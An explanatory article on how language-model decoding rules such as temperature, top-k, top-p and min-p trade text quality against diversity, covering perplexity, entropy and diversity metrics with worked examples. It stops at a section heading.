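# The trade-off between quality and diversity in language-model decoding

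## How does a language model choose its words, and what does perplexity measure?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A decoding rule then uses those probabilities to choose each token, and the same model can produce very different text under different rules. Rules that stick to the most likely tokens produce text with few odd phrases, but the outputs resemble one another and can become repetitive. Looser rules produce more varied text, some of it bad. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between quality, which is how good each output is, and diversity, which is how much the outputs differ when a model answers the same prompt many times.

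Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the prompt "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four tokens. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so every run continues with "all". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so five runs might give "the", "all", "your", "all" and "the". In a hundred sampled runs, "that" would appear about eight times, though greedy decoding would never choose it.

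The model adds each chosen token to the prompt, then computes new probabilities for the next one. In principle, greedy decoding therefore produces the same text every time, while two sampled texts that differ at the first token have different prompts for the second. Hewitt notes in *Generation Algorithms*, a lecture note from Columbia University, that greedy outputs sometimes vary in large served systems, because tiny rounding differences between runs can change which token is chosen when the top probabilities are close. This variation comes from the hardware and does not reflect the model's probabilities.

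The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 after "all". The continuation "all the" then has a probability of 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. Since every factor is at most one, the product shrinks quickly as tokens are added. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of less than one in 10³⁰, even though there may be nothing wrong with the text.

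### Decoding rules

Greedy decoding picks, at each step, the token w with the highest P(w | text so far). This takes little compute, but it does not reliably find the most probable text. If we keep the invented 0.5 for "the" after "all", and suppose that the model gives "memories" a probability of 0.8 after "the", then "the memories" has a probability of 0.33 × 0.8 = 0.26, which is higher than the 0.22 of "all the". Greedy decoding misses "the memories" because it picked "all" instead of "the" at the first step.

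The usual fix is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and retains only the most probable results. With a beam of two, it would keep both "all" and "the" after the first step and find "the memories" at the second. It is still an approximation. Hewitt points out that the number of candidate texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length, which is far too many to search. Beam search has done well in machine translation, where the source sentence tightly constrains the output, but Jurafsky and Martin note that people prefer sampled text for most other tasks.

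Plain sampling draws each token at random according to the model's unaltered probabilities. Claude Shannon proposed generating text this way in 1948. The method's weakness is the tail of the distribution. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them absurd in any given place, and their tiny probabilities add up. If the absurd tokens hold 2 percent of the probability at every step, a 200-token text will contain about four of them. Each one stays in the context used to generate the rest of the text.

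Temperature is one way to shrink the tail. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P′(w) = P(w)^(1/T) ÷ Σ P(v)^(1/T), with the sum running over all tokens v

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the rule squares each probability, which favours the most likely tokens: "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" drops from 0.08 to 0.02. At T = 0.1 "all" reaches 0.95, and as T approaches zero the rule becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect. T = 2 raises "that" to 0.15, and a very high temperature would bring all four tokens close to 0.25. Software gets the same result by dividing the model's raw scores, called logits, by T before converting them into probabilities.

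Unlike temperature, truncation rules remove some tokens altogether. They select a set of acceptable tokens, give every other token a probability of zero, and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, with only one token in the set.

The simplest of these rules is top-k, which keeps the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, it keeps "all" and "the", and dividing their probabilities by their sum, 0.77, gives 0.57 and 0.43. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) observed that some contexts have dozens or hundreds of reasonable next tokens and others only one or two, so any fixed k is too small in some contexts and too large in others. The paper proposed top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9, the running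 total in the example goes from 0.44 to 0.77 to 0.92, so the rule stops after the third token, "your".

Min-p, from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, measures each token against the leader. It keeps a token w if

P(w) ≥ b × P(likeliest token)

where b is a base value that the user sets. With b = 0.2 the threshold is 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.088, which "your" clears and "that" narrowly misses. Nguyen and colleagues recommend values between 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.1 all four tokens would stay.

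| Token | Plain sampling | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.15 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| that | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p and min-p agree here, but they differ when the model is nearly certain and the user has raised the temperature. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent. A temperature of 3 lowers that to 34.4 percent, with "sunlight" at 8.1 percent and "water" at 3.4 percent. Top-p must keep enough tokens to reach 90 percent of the probability, so it lets in "water", "moisture" and many others. Min-p with b = 0.1 sets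 its threshold at 3.44 percent and keeps only "light" and "sunlight". The standard implementation of min-p applies the temperature before truncating, so a higher temperature can bring back tokens that the filter would otherwise have removed. In the toy example, "that" survives min-p at T = 2.

### Entropy, log loss and perplexity

All the measures that follow are based on the surprise of a token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with probability one has a surprise of zero. With natural logarithms, "all" has a surprise of 0.82 and "that" has a surprise of 2.53.

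Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution about its own samples:

H = −Σ P(w) log P(w)

The entropy of the four tokens is 1.21. An even split among them would give the maximum, 1.39, and the greedy column of the table has an entropy of zero because its outcome is certain. Entropy is therefore the basic measure of diversity, though there are other measures that compare finished texts. The entropy of whole texts is defined the same way, as the average surprise over many texts drawn from the model.

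Log loss is the same average with one substitution. The texts come from people, and the model only scores them. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, write the two side by side, with p for the model:

entropy = average of −log p(text) over texts that the model generates

log loss = average of −log p(text) over texts that people wrote

Cao and colleagues call a model entropy-calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates matches its log loss on human text. Too much entropy goes with incoherent text and too little with repetitive text. Training minimises the same log loss. At each position in a human text, the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts the model to give the true token a higher probability.

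Perplexity puts average surprise on a more readable scale. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token, or equivalently

perplexity = P(w₁, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The toy distribution, with an entropy of 1.21, has a perplexity of 3.37. The two-token continuation "all the", with a probability of 0.22, has a perplexity of 2.13. Taking the n-th root allows comparison between texts of different lengths, since raw probabilities always fall as a text grows. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends heavily on how a model cuts text into tokens, so it is best to compare only models that cut text the same way.

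Perplexity depends on both a text and the model that scores it. Researchers use the term for several different pairings of text and model, which causes much of the confusion about low perplexity.

Held-out perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text that it did not see in training, and lower is better. At every position the model receives the true human words so far, regardless of what it would have written. The usual score does not depend on the decoding rule, so switching from sampling to greedy decoding does not change it. Scoring human text under the sharpened probabilities instead typically makes perplexity worse. Wherever a human author wrote "that", T = 0.5 raises the surprise from 2.53 to about 3.9, and top-k with k = 2 makes it infinite because the rule gives the word zero probability. Cao and colleagues therefore treat higher log loss as the drawback of truncation.

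Self-perplexity scores generated text with the model that produced it. Holtzman and colleagues used it to compare decoding rules. The score has to use the model's unsharpened probabilities, at T = 1 and with no truncation. Greedy decoding gives its chosen token a sharpened probability of 1, so scoring with the sharpened probabilities would give every greedy text a perplexity of 1. Self-perplexity normally falls as decoding becomes greedier. For the first token of the toy example, it is 3.37 under plain sampling (the exponential of the entropy), 2.78 at T = 0.5 and 2.27 under greedy decoding. The model is the same in all three cases, so the lower values don't mean that it models English better.

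Generative perplexity also scores generated text, but with a separate model that stays fixed:

generative perplexity = exp(total surprise of the scoring model ÷ total number of tokens)

Generative perplexity is common in work on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps rather than writing from left to right. According to *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), researchers can't use ordinary held-out perplexity because nobody can efficiently compute the probability that such a model assigns to a given text. They therefore generate samples and score them with an older left-to-right model. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), for instance, uses GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019. The score measures how predictable the samples are to the older model. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for diffusion models, states that this is not the generating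 model's held-out perplexity.

Generative perplexity usually falls too when decoding gets greedier, because tokens to which one model assigns high probability are mostly likely under another, though the two models can disagree. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), which uses GPT-2 as its scorer, reports that highly repetitive text scores far below real text and near-noise scores far above it. A low score can therefore come from either fluent or repetitive text.

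### Base models, post-training and mode collapse

Decoding uses the model's probabilities, which training determines. A base model has learned only to predict text, which makes it an unreliable assistant. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, reproduce an example in which someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is quite a plausible continuation of the text, since such requests often come in lists.

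Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning, one part of it, continues the next-token training on examples of requests paired with good responses. Developers also collect judgements about which of two responses people prefer, and train the model towards the preferred kind. They may also reward outputs directly, for instance when a program can check that an answer is correct. All of this training changes the next-token probabilities. If it raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.99, plain sampling at T = 1 will almost always choose "all", as greedy decoding would, even though the decoding rule hasn't changed.

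An extreme version of this is usually called mode collapse, a term from image generation. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell those images from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, described a failure it called "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different random inputs to the same output. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) uses both names for this problem and adds that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, as when a generator keeps producing different views of the same dog. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, and a collapsed generator covers only some of the peaks in its data.

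*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, brought the term "mode collapse" into discussion of language models. It examined text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave nearly the same answer to a question each time, even at a temperature of 1. The post and its original title attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training. A correction later withdrew the claim because credible sources had reported that OpenAI trained this model by another method.

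In language models, collapse means that outputs concentrate on a few of the acceptable answers. Greedy decoding gives the same answer to a prompt every time, whatever the model, so repeated answers are evidence of collapse in the model only when the decoder samples from the model's full, unsharpened probabilities.

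## Why does favouring likely words lower perplexity and diversity together?

Lowering the temperature makes a model's text more predictable and its samples more alike. A short calculation shows that the variance of the model's log probabilities determines how quickly both changes happen.

### The variance of log probability

Let b = 1/T, so that b rises as the temperature falls. (It is unrelated to the base value in min-p.) Let x be one possible outcome, either a single token or a complete text, and let p(x) be its probability before any sharpening. In this notation the temperature rule, or tempering, replaces p with

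p_b(x) = p(x)^b ÷ Z(b), where Z(b) = Σ p(x)^b

Write M(b) for the average of log p(x) when x comes from p_b. Self-perplexity uses the unsharpened probabilities, so it falls whenever M(b) rises.

Differentiating log Z(b) gives M(b) itself:

d log Z / db = Σ p(x)^b log p(x) ÷ Z(b) = M(b)

Since log p_b(x) = b log p(x) − log Z(b), it follows that

d log p_b(x) / db = log p(x) − M(b)

As b rises, an outcome gains probability if its log p is above the current average and loses probability if it is below. The average itself therefore changes at the rate

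dM / db = Σ p_b(x) × (log p(x) − M(b)) × log p(x) = V(b)

where V(b) is the variance of log p under p_b. Entropy takes one more line. It is minus the average of log p_b, so H(b) = log Z(b) − b M(b), and

dH / db = M(b) − M(b) − b V(b) = −b V(b)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves the first result, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves the second. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) contains much the same proof for entropy.

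A variance is never negative, so cooling can't lower the expected log p or raise the entropy. At T = 1, the average surprise and the entropy fall at the same rate. Below T = 1, b is greater than one, so the entropy falls faster than the average surprise. Temperature has no effect when all possible outcomes are equally likely, because the variance is then zero, and little effect when the model is almost certain.

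For four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the variance of log p is 0.36 at T = 1 and 0.14 at T = 0.5.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.68, 0.25, 0.06, 0.01 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Self-perplexity | 3.13 | 2.48 | 2.00 |
| Exponential of entropy | 3.13 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Held-out perplexity, if p is the truth | 3.13 | 3.58 | infinite |

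The exponential of entropy measures the effective number of choices, which drops from about three to one. Self-perplexity falls only to 2 because the most likely token has probability one half under p. The last row assumes that human writers choose among the four tokens exactly as p predicts. Cooling then makes the model worse at predicting their choices because it lowers the probability of the rarer tokens, to zero under greedy decoding.

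Mattei and Loureiro point out that a cooler distribution is more concentrated in a strong sense called majorisation: the top token holds a larger share of the probability, and so do the top two together, the top three, and so on. Most reasonable measures of diversity therefore fall along with entropy. Truncation concentrates the distribution for a single choice in the same way, and it raises the average log p by removing the lowest values. In the example, top-k with k = 2 leaves probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, which lowers self-perplexity to 2.42 and the effective number of choices to 1.94.

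All of this holds for one prompt at a time, but Mattei and Loureiro warn that it can fail for answers pooled over many prompts. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to one yes-or-no question and 0.4 to another. If users ask the two equally often, sampling gives "yes" 65 percent of the time. Greedy decoding always answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, so the pooled answers split evenly and look more diverse, even though each question gets only one answer.

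Tomihari and Sato give a general condition for when cooling also improves the text. If every output has a score, such as one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, raising b changes the average score at a rate equal to the covariance between the score and log p. Raising b therefore helps exactly when better outputs tend to be more probable. They tested this with power sampling, an approximate way of tempering whole texts, at b = 4. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51 to 71 percent. Power sampling also made a randomly initialised model produce text with a higher probability under that model, but its accuracy stayed at zero. They also built artificial scores that correlated with log p to different degrees, and found that the gain grew roughly in line with the covariance.

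### Perplexity as entropy plus divergence

The same link between perplexity and diversity appears when a separate model does the scoring. Let G be the distribution of generated texts and R the scoring model. The average surprise of R at text from G, called the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

−Σ G(x) log R(x) = −Σ G(x) log G(x) + Σ G(x) log (G(x) ÷ R(x)) = H(G) + KL(G || R)

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when G and R are the same distribution and positive otherwise. Generative perplexity rises and falls with the sum of the two parts, so it can fall either because the generator's distribution has moved closer to the scorer's or because the generator's output has become less varied.

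In the worked example, when the output is scored with the unsharpened p, the divergence at T = 1 is zero and the entropy is 1.14. At T = 0.5, the divergence is 0.10 and the entropy is 0.81. Under greedy decoding, the divergence is 0.69 and the entropy is zero. Lowering the temperature moves the output away from the model's distribution, but the total falls because entropy drops by more than the divergence rises.

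*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) applies this to comparisons between diffusion language models. If the divergence stays the same and entropy drops by δ per token, generative perplexity falls by a factor of e^δ. An entropy drop of 0.1 per token therefore lowers perplexity from 20 to 18.1, even though the generator matches the scoring model no more closely. If two generators have the same generative perplexity, the one with higher entropy is closer to the scoring model.

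Held-out perplexity doesn't have this problem. The model p scores text written by people, so if D is the distribution of that text, the average surprise is H(D) + KL(D || p). *Hacking Generative Perplexity* points out that H(D) is the same for every model tested on the same text, so any difference in score must come from the divergence. With generative perplexity, the entropy is that of the system being tested, so a system can game the score by lowering its entropy.

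### Coverage and precision

What a KL divergence measures depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(D || p) is an average over human texts, and it becomes very large if people write something to which the model gives almost no probability. A low value therefore requires coverage, meaning that the model gives reasonable probability to everything people write. KL(p || D) is an average over the model's own texts, and it becomes very large if the model produces things that people would almost never write. A low value here requires precision, but it is possible even if the model leaves out most of what people write.

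In the worked example, where p is the true distribution, greedy decoding has an infinite coverage error because it gives zero probability to three tokens that people use. Its precision error is only 0.69 because the one token it produces is a good one.

Training minimises log loss on human text, which means minimising KL(D || p), the coverage cost. This barely penalises a model for giving bad text a small probability. If absurd tokens hold 2 percent of the probability at every step, as in the earlier case, and the model otherwise matches human writing perfectly, every sensible token has 98 percent of its proper probability. Held-out perplexity rises by only 2 percent, for instance from 20 to 20.4. But the precision cost is infinite if people never write the absurd tokens.

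Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, use this asymmetry to explain why plain samples from GPT-2 were poor. Training ensured that good text had a high probability, but not that all high-probability text was good. People reading samples notice the bad text, but not the good text the model fails to produce. Training provides coverage, and sharpening the distribution afterwards improves precision but raises the log loss on human text.

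Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.05 for models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, using encyclopedia articles, stories and code. Lowering the temperature reduced entropy but increased log loss on the human-written continuations.

### The best exchange at a given entropy

If a decoder must give up some entropy, tempering the whole distribution gives the largest possible gain in average log probability. Zhang and colleagues state this in terms of divergence in their Proposition 1. Among all distributions Q with a given entropy, the one that minimises KL(Q || p) is p raised to some power and rescaled. The two statements are equivalent by the identity from the previous section. When the entropy of Q is fixed, lowering KL(Q || p) means raising the average log probability, under p, of text from Q.

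Zhang and colleagues prove it with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter proof. Take any Q with the same entropy as p_b. A KL divergence can't be negative, so

KL(Q || p_b) = −H(Q) − b × (average of log p under Q) + log Z(b) ≥ 0

The left side is zero when Q is p_b. Since H(Q) = H(p_b), the average of log p can't be higher under Q than under p_b.

In the top-k example, k = 2 gave a self-perplexity of 2.42 and an effective number of choices of 1.94. Tempering at about T = 0.39 gives the same 1.94 choices with a lower self-perplexity of 2.32. It keeps a little probability on the two rare tokens and offsets this by favouring the top token more strongly.

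Mattei and Loureiro trace a version of the theorem back to at least 1978. They add the conditions that every outcome has nonzero probability and that there is a single most likely outcome. If two outcomes tie for most likely, lowering the temperature can never bring the entropy below one bit, the entropy of a fair coin toss.

The theorem is about probability under the model, which is only a proxy for quality. Human raters preferred text from ordinary decoding rules to the output of Zhang and colleagues' approximate sampler for whole-text tempering. Very probable text is also often poor, a problem known as the likelihood trap.

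### Whole texts and single tokens

Everything so far applies to a distribution that the decoder tempers as a whole. Temperature does this for a single token. Doing it for a complete text would mean raising the probability of every possible text to the power b and dividing by the sum of the results. That sum has too many terms to compute directly, so software tempers each next-token distribution separately during generation.

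This is a different operation. Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues proves it with a small tree. The first token is A or B, each with a probability of 0.5. Each has two possible endings, and at T = 0.5 the two methods give the following results:

| Complete text | Original | Each token tempered | Whole text tempered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first ending | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A, second ending | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
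| B, first ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| B, second ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Whole-text tempering squares the four probabilities, so A has a weight of 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17 and B has 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. After rescaling, A has a probability of 0.5763 and B has 0.4237. Token-by-token temperature can't produce this result because A and B start with equal probabilities and stay equal at every temperature, even if the decoder uses a different temperature at each step.

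Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe the difference as a sum of powers against a power of sums. Whole-text tempering raises the probability of each complete text to the power b, then adds up those that begin with a given token. Token-by-token temperature adds them up first. It therefore favours a token with many unlikely continuations, while whole-text tempering favours a token with a few likely ones. Tomihari and Sato give the exact size of the gap. Let q_A(z) be the probability of each ending z once the text has started with A, and likewise for B. Then

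(odds of A against B, whole text) ÷ (odds of A against B, token by token) = Σ q_A(z)^b ÷ Σ q_B(z)^b

In the tree, the right side is (0.2² + 0.8²) ÷ (0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.36, which is also 0.5763 ÷ 0.4237. To make this correction, a decoder would need information about all the possible endings, which the next-token probabilities alone don't contain.

Tempering each word separately can affect diversity differently from tempering the whole text. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) give the example of a model choosing among three actions, "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with a probability of 0.3. The remaining 0.1 goes to irrelevant answers, which a user might hope to remove by lowering the temperature. Because two of the three actions begin with "tap", it starts out twice as likely as "close" to be the first word. With word-by-word tempering, it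 becomes four times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, and the probability of "close door" approaches zero as the temperature does. Whole-text tempering would keep the three actions equally likely at every temperature and remove only the irrelevant answers.

The two methods also affect coverage differently. Under whole-text tempering, the log loss on human text changes as b increases at a rate of M(b) minus the average of log p on that text. At T = 1, this rate equals log loss minus entropy. If a model's entropy is higher than its log loss, a little whole-text cooling lowers both. Log loss reaches its minimum at the temperature where the tempered model's entropy and log loss are equal. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) used a similar argument to show that one can correct a model's entropy without making its perplexity worse.

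Cao and colleagues found that the base models they tested had more entropy than log loss, but lowering the token-by-token temperature still raised their log loss. We would expect this because training has already fitted each next-token distribution to human text at T = 1, and the excess entropy builds up only when the model continues from its own output.

### Where the exact result stops

When temperature is applied token by token, the variance formula still holds for each next-token distribution as long as the preceding text is fixed. But lowering the temperature also changes which preceding texts are likely, and some lead to more varied continuations than others. The entropy of a two-token text is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of the second given the first. A lower temperature can make the model more likely to start with a token that almost anything could follow.

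Mattei and Loureiro built a two-token example in which lowering the temperature can raise entropy. Each token is 0 or 1, and the first is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 after a 1, but only 0.01 after a 0. Cooling from T = 1 to T = 1/3 lowers the total entropy from 1.074 to 1.058. Cooling further to T = 0.1 raises it to 1.077, because the first token is now 1 about 60 percent of the time, and the second token is still uncertain after a 1. Between T = 1/3 and T = 0.1, the average surprise also rises from 1.064 to 1.106, so self-perplexity rises as well. As decoding becomes fully greedy, entropy falls to zero, but the average surprise keeps rising to 1.35 because the output is always two 1s.

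Real models can show a similar reversal. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) treated the surprise of a text at T = 1 as its energy and measured the rate at which average energy changes with temperature, which physicists call heat capacity. For a distribution tempered in one piece, this rate is V(b) ÷ T², which can't be negative. They found that it can be negative for a language model, so the model's average surprise can fall as the temperature rises.

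Such reversals seem to be exceptions at the temperatures people normally use. In Cao and colleagues' tests, on outputs of up to 1,024 tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 lowered entropy. Zhang and colleagues found that the entropy of GPT-2's 30-token continuations varied smoothly with temperature, top-k and top-p. Tomihari and Sato's mathematics model had an average log p per token of −0.316 under plain sampling and −0.061 with a token-by-token temperature of 0.25, or self-perplexities of about 1.37 and 1.06. Power sampling reached −0.077, slightly lower than token-by-token temperature. This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which is about the log probability of the whole text under exact distributions with equal entropy.

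Perplexity and entropy therefore provably fall together when the temperature is lowered for a single token, or for complete texts if the decoder applies temperature to the probability of each whole text. With ordinary temperature, which is applied to each token in turn, the two usually fall together over a long text in practice, but this is not guaranteed for every model.

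## How is the diversity of outputs measured?

Diversity can be measured within a single text or across a set of texts, and the two kinds of measure can rank models differently. Suppose a model answers every request for a short story with the same paragraph about a lighthouse keeper. The paragraph has a rich vocabulary and hardly repeats a word, so it scores well on any measure of variety within a text, but a user who asks fifty times gets only one story. Another model might write fifty stories with different plots, all in the same plain vocabulary. It would score lower on variety within each text, even though its set of stories is far more varied.

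Diversity is a property of a set of outputs. To measure it, researchers sample several outputs for one prompt, score the set, and average the scores over many prompts. Most measures compare the finished texts instead of using the natural score, the entropy of the model's distribution over whole texts, because that entropy requires access to the model's probabilities and treats two paraphrases of the same answer as different outcomes. Variety within a single text is a separate property that matters for detecting repetition. Researchers often measure it with unigram entropy, the entropy of the text's word frequencies, and report it alongside generative perplexity.

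### Comparing words

Suppose two models each give four answers to the question "Where should we go on holiday?"

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| You should visit Norway. | Norway would be lovely. |
| You should visit Egypt. | Try the Norwegian fjords. |
| You should visit Peru. | Head north to Oslo. |
| You should visit Japan. | I'd pick Norway myself. |

Set A suggests four countries in one phrasing, and set B suggests Norway four times in different words.

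The simplest measure is distinct-n, the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the set divided by the total number of n-grams. Set A has 7 different words out of 16, so its distinct-1 is 0.44. Set B has 15 out of 16, so its distinct-1 is 0.94. Their distinct-2 scores, which count pairs of words, are 0.50 and 1.00 respectively.

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used distinct-1 and distinct-2 to study chatbots that kept giving safe replies. One of their models ranked "I don't know" first whether the question was about its name, its age or what it was doing. On Twitter conversations, they reranked candidate replies partly by how well each reply predicted the message it answered. This raised distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.270. They noted that an added step to diversify the candidates varied their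 wording but not their meaning, producing pairs such as "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because every extra word adds to the total but only some words are new. Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1940s when they used the same ratio to study children's speech, according to Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*. Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), replaces the total number of words C with the number of different words one would expect from C even draws on a vocabulary of size V. If N is the number of different words in the set, then

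EAD = N ÷ (V × [1 − ((V − 1) ÷ V)^C])

With a vocabulary of 30,522, the divisor is about 14,700 for a set of 20,000 words. Doubling the set to 40,000 words raises the divisor only to about 22,300, so the score penalizes longer texts less. For a few hundred words, the divisor is almost equal to C and the correction makes little difference. Liu and colleagues compared the two scores with human ratings of ten dialogue systems. The correction raised the rank correlation with those ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday conversations, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on film dialogue.

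Self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Texygen*, adapts BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in one or more reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each output using all the other outputs as references and averages the results, so a higher value means less diversity. In set A, each sentence shares three of its four words and two of its three word pairs with the others. If only single words and pairs are counted, Self-BLEU is the geometric mean of 3/4 and 2/3, or 0.71. Set B has no repeated pairs, so it scores zero, the best possible result.

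Both measures also depend on the number of outputs, since a phrase is more likely to recur in a larger set. This matters when researchers compare fifty samples from a model with only three answers from people. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, therefore compared texts two at a time and averaged over the pairs. Adding more outputs then makes the estimate more stable without systematically raising or lowering it.

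### Comparing meaning

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, gave the general recipe for such averages. Any score for the similarity of two texts becomes a measure of diversity if one averages it over all pairs and reverses the sign:

diversity = −(average of similarity(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i, j)

The most common measure of diversity today is based on the similarity of sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. One minus the average cosine similarity gives the mean distance between outputs. Embeddings can place "Head north to Oslo" and "Norway would be lovely" close together even though they share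 no words. But "You should visit Norway" and "You should visit Egypt" may also be close, since both are short pieces of travel advice.

Another approach uses a natural language inference classifier, a model that predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. One such score adds a point for each contradiction and subtracts a point for each entailment. It works best when outputs contain claims that can't all be true. A person could visit all four countries suggested in set A, so the suggestions don't contradict each other, and the set could score near zero even though its four answers are different.

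The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of different outputs. For n outputs, it starts from an n × n table of pairwise similarities with ones on the diagonal, divides the table by n, and finds its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. These sum to one, so we can treat them like probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If similarity is 1 for two answers that name the same country and 0 otherwise, set A has a Vendi score of 4 and set B has a score of 1. The word-based measures rank the two sets in the opposite order.

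| Measure | Set A | Set B | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.44 | 0.94 | B |
| Distinct-2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.71 | 0 | B |
| Vendi score, by country | 4 | 1 | A |

The Vendi score can also differ between sets that have the same mean distance. If four outputs form two pairs of duplicates, with a similarity of zero between the pairs, the average similarity is one third and the Vendi score is 2. If instead all four outputs have a similarity of one third to each other, the average is the same but the Vendi score is 3.46. Both measures are only as good as the similarity function they use, which in practice is usually an embedding model.

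Tevet and Berant tested how well such measures detect differences in content. They asked crowd workers to write sets of answers whose content was either diverse or similar, and to vary the wording in both cases. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one set ranged from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?", while another contained five versions of "not much". Distinct n-grams could not separate the two kinds of set. Measures based on neural networks did better, and human raters did much better than any automatic measure. When the researchers varied a language model's temperature, the n-gram measures tracked it well. They concluded that decoding settings mostly change the form of a text rather than its content, although their evidence came from GPT-2-era models.

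### Using the model's probabilities

If the model's probabilities are available, we can measure diversity without comparing texts by using the branching factor, which is the effective number of choices the model has per token after any temperature or truncation is applied. Even a branching factor of 1.2 over 100 tokens corresponds to an effective number of 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, outputs, but they might all be rewordings of the same answer.

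Log loss on human text, which measures coverage, is only a partial guide to diversity. Tevet and Berant point out that a model giving every word in the vocabulary the same probability has the highest possible diversity but a terrible perplexity, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean low diversity. Log loss also usually doesn't account for the decoding rule.

Reverse perplexity, which *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes, is one measure that takes the decoding rule into account. Researchers generate a collection of texts, train a second model on them, and measure that model's perplexity on human writing. If the collection covers only a few topics and styles, the second model predicts everything else badly. But it also predicts human writing badly if the collection is varied but full of errors, so this score too mixes diversity with quality.

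### Counting only acceptable outputs

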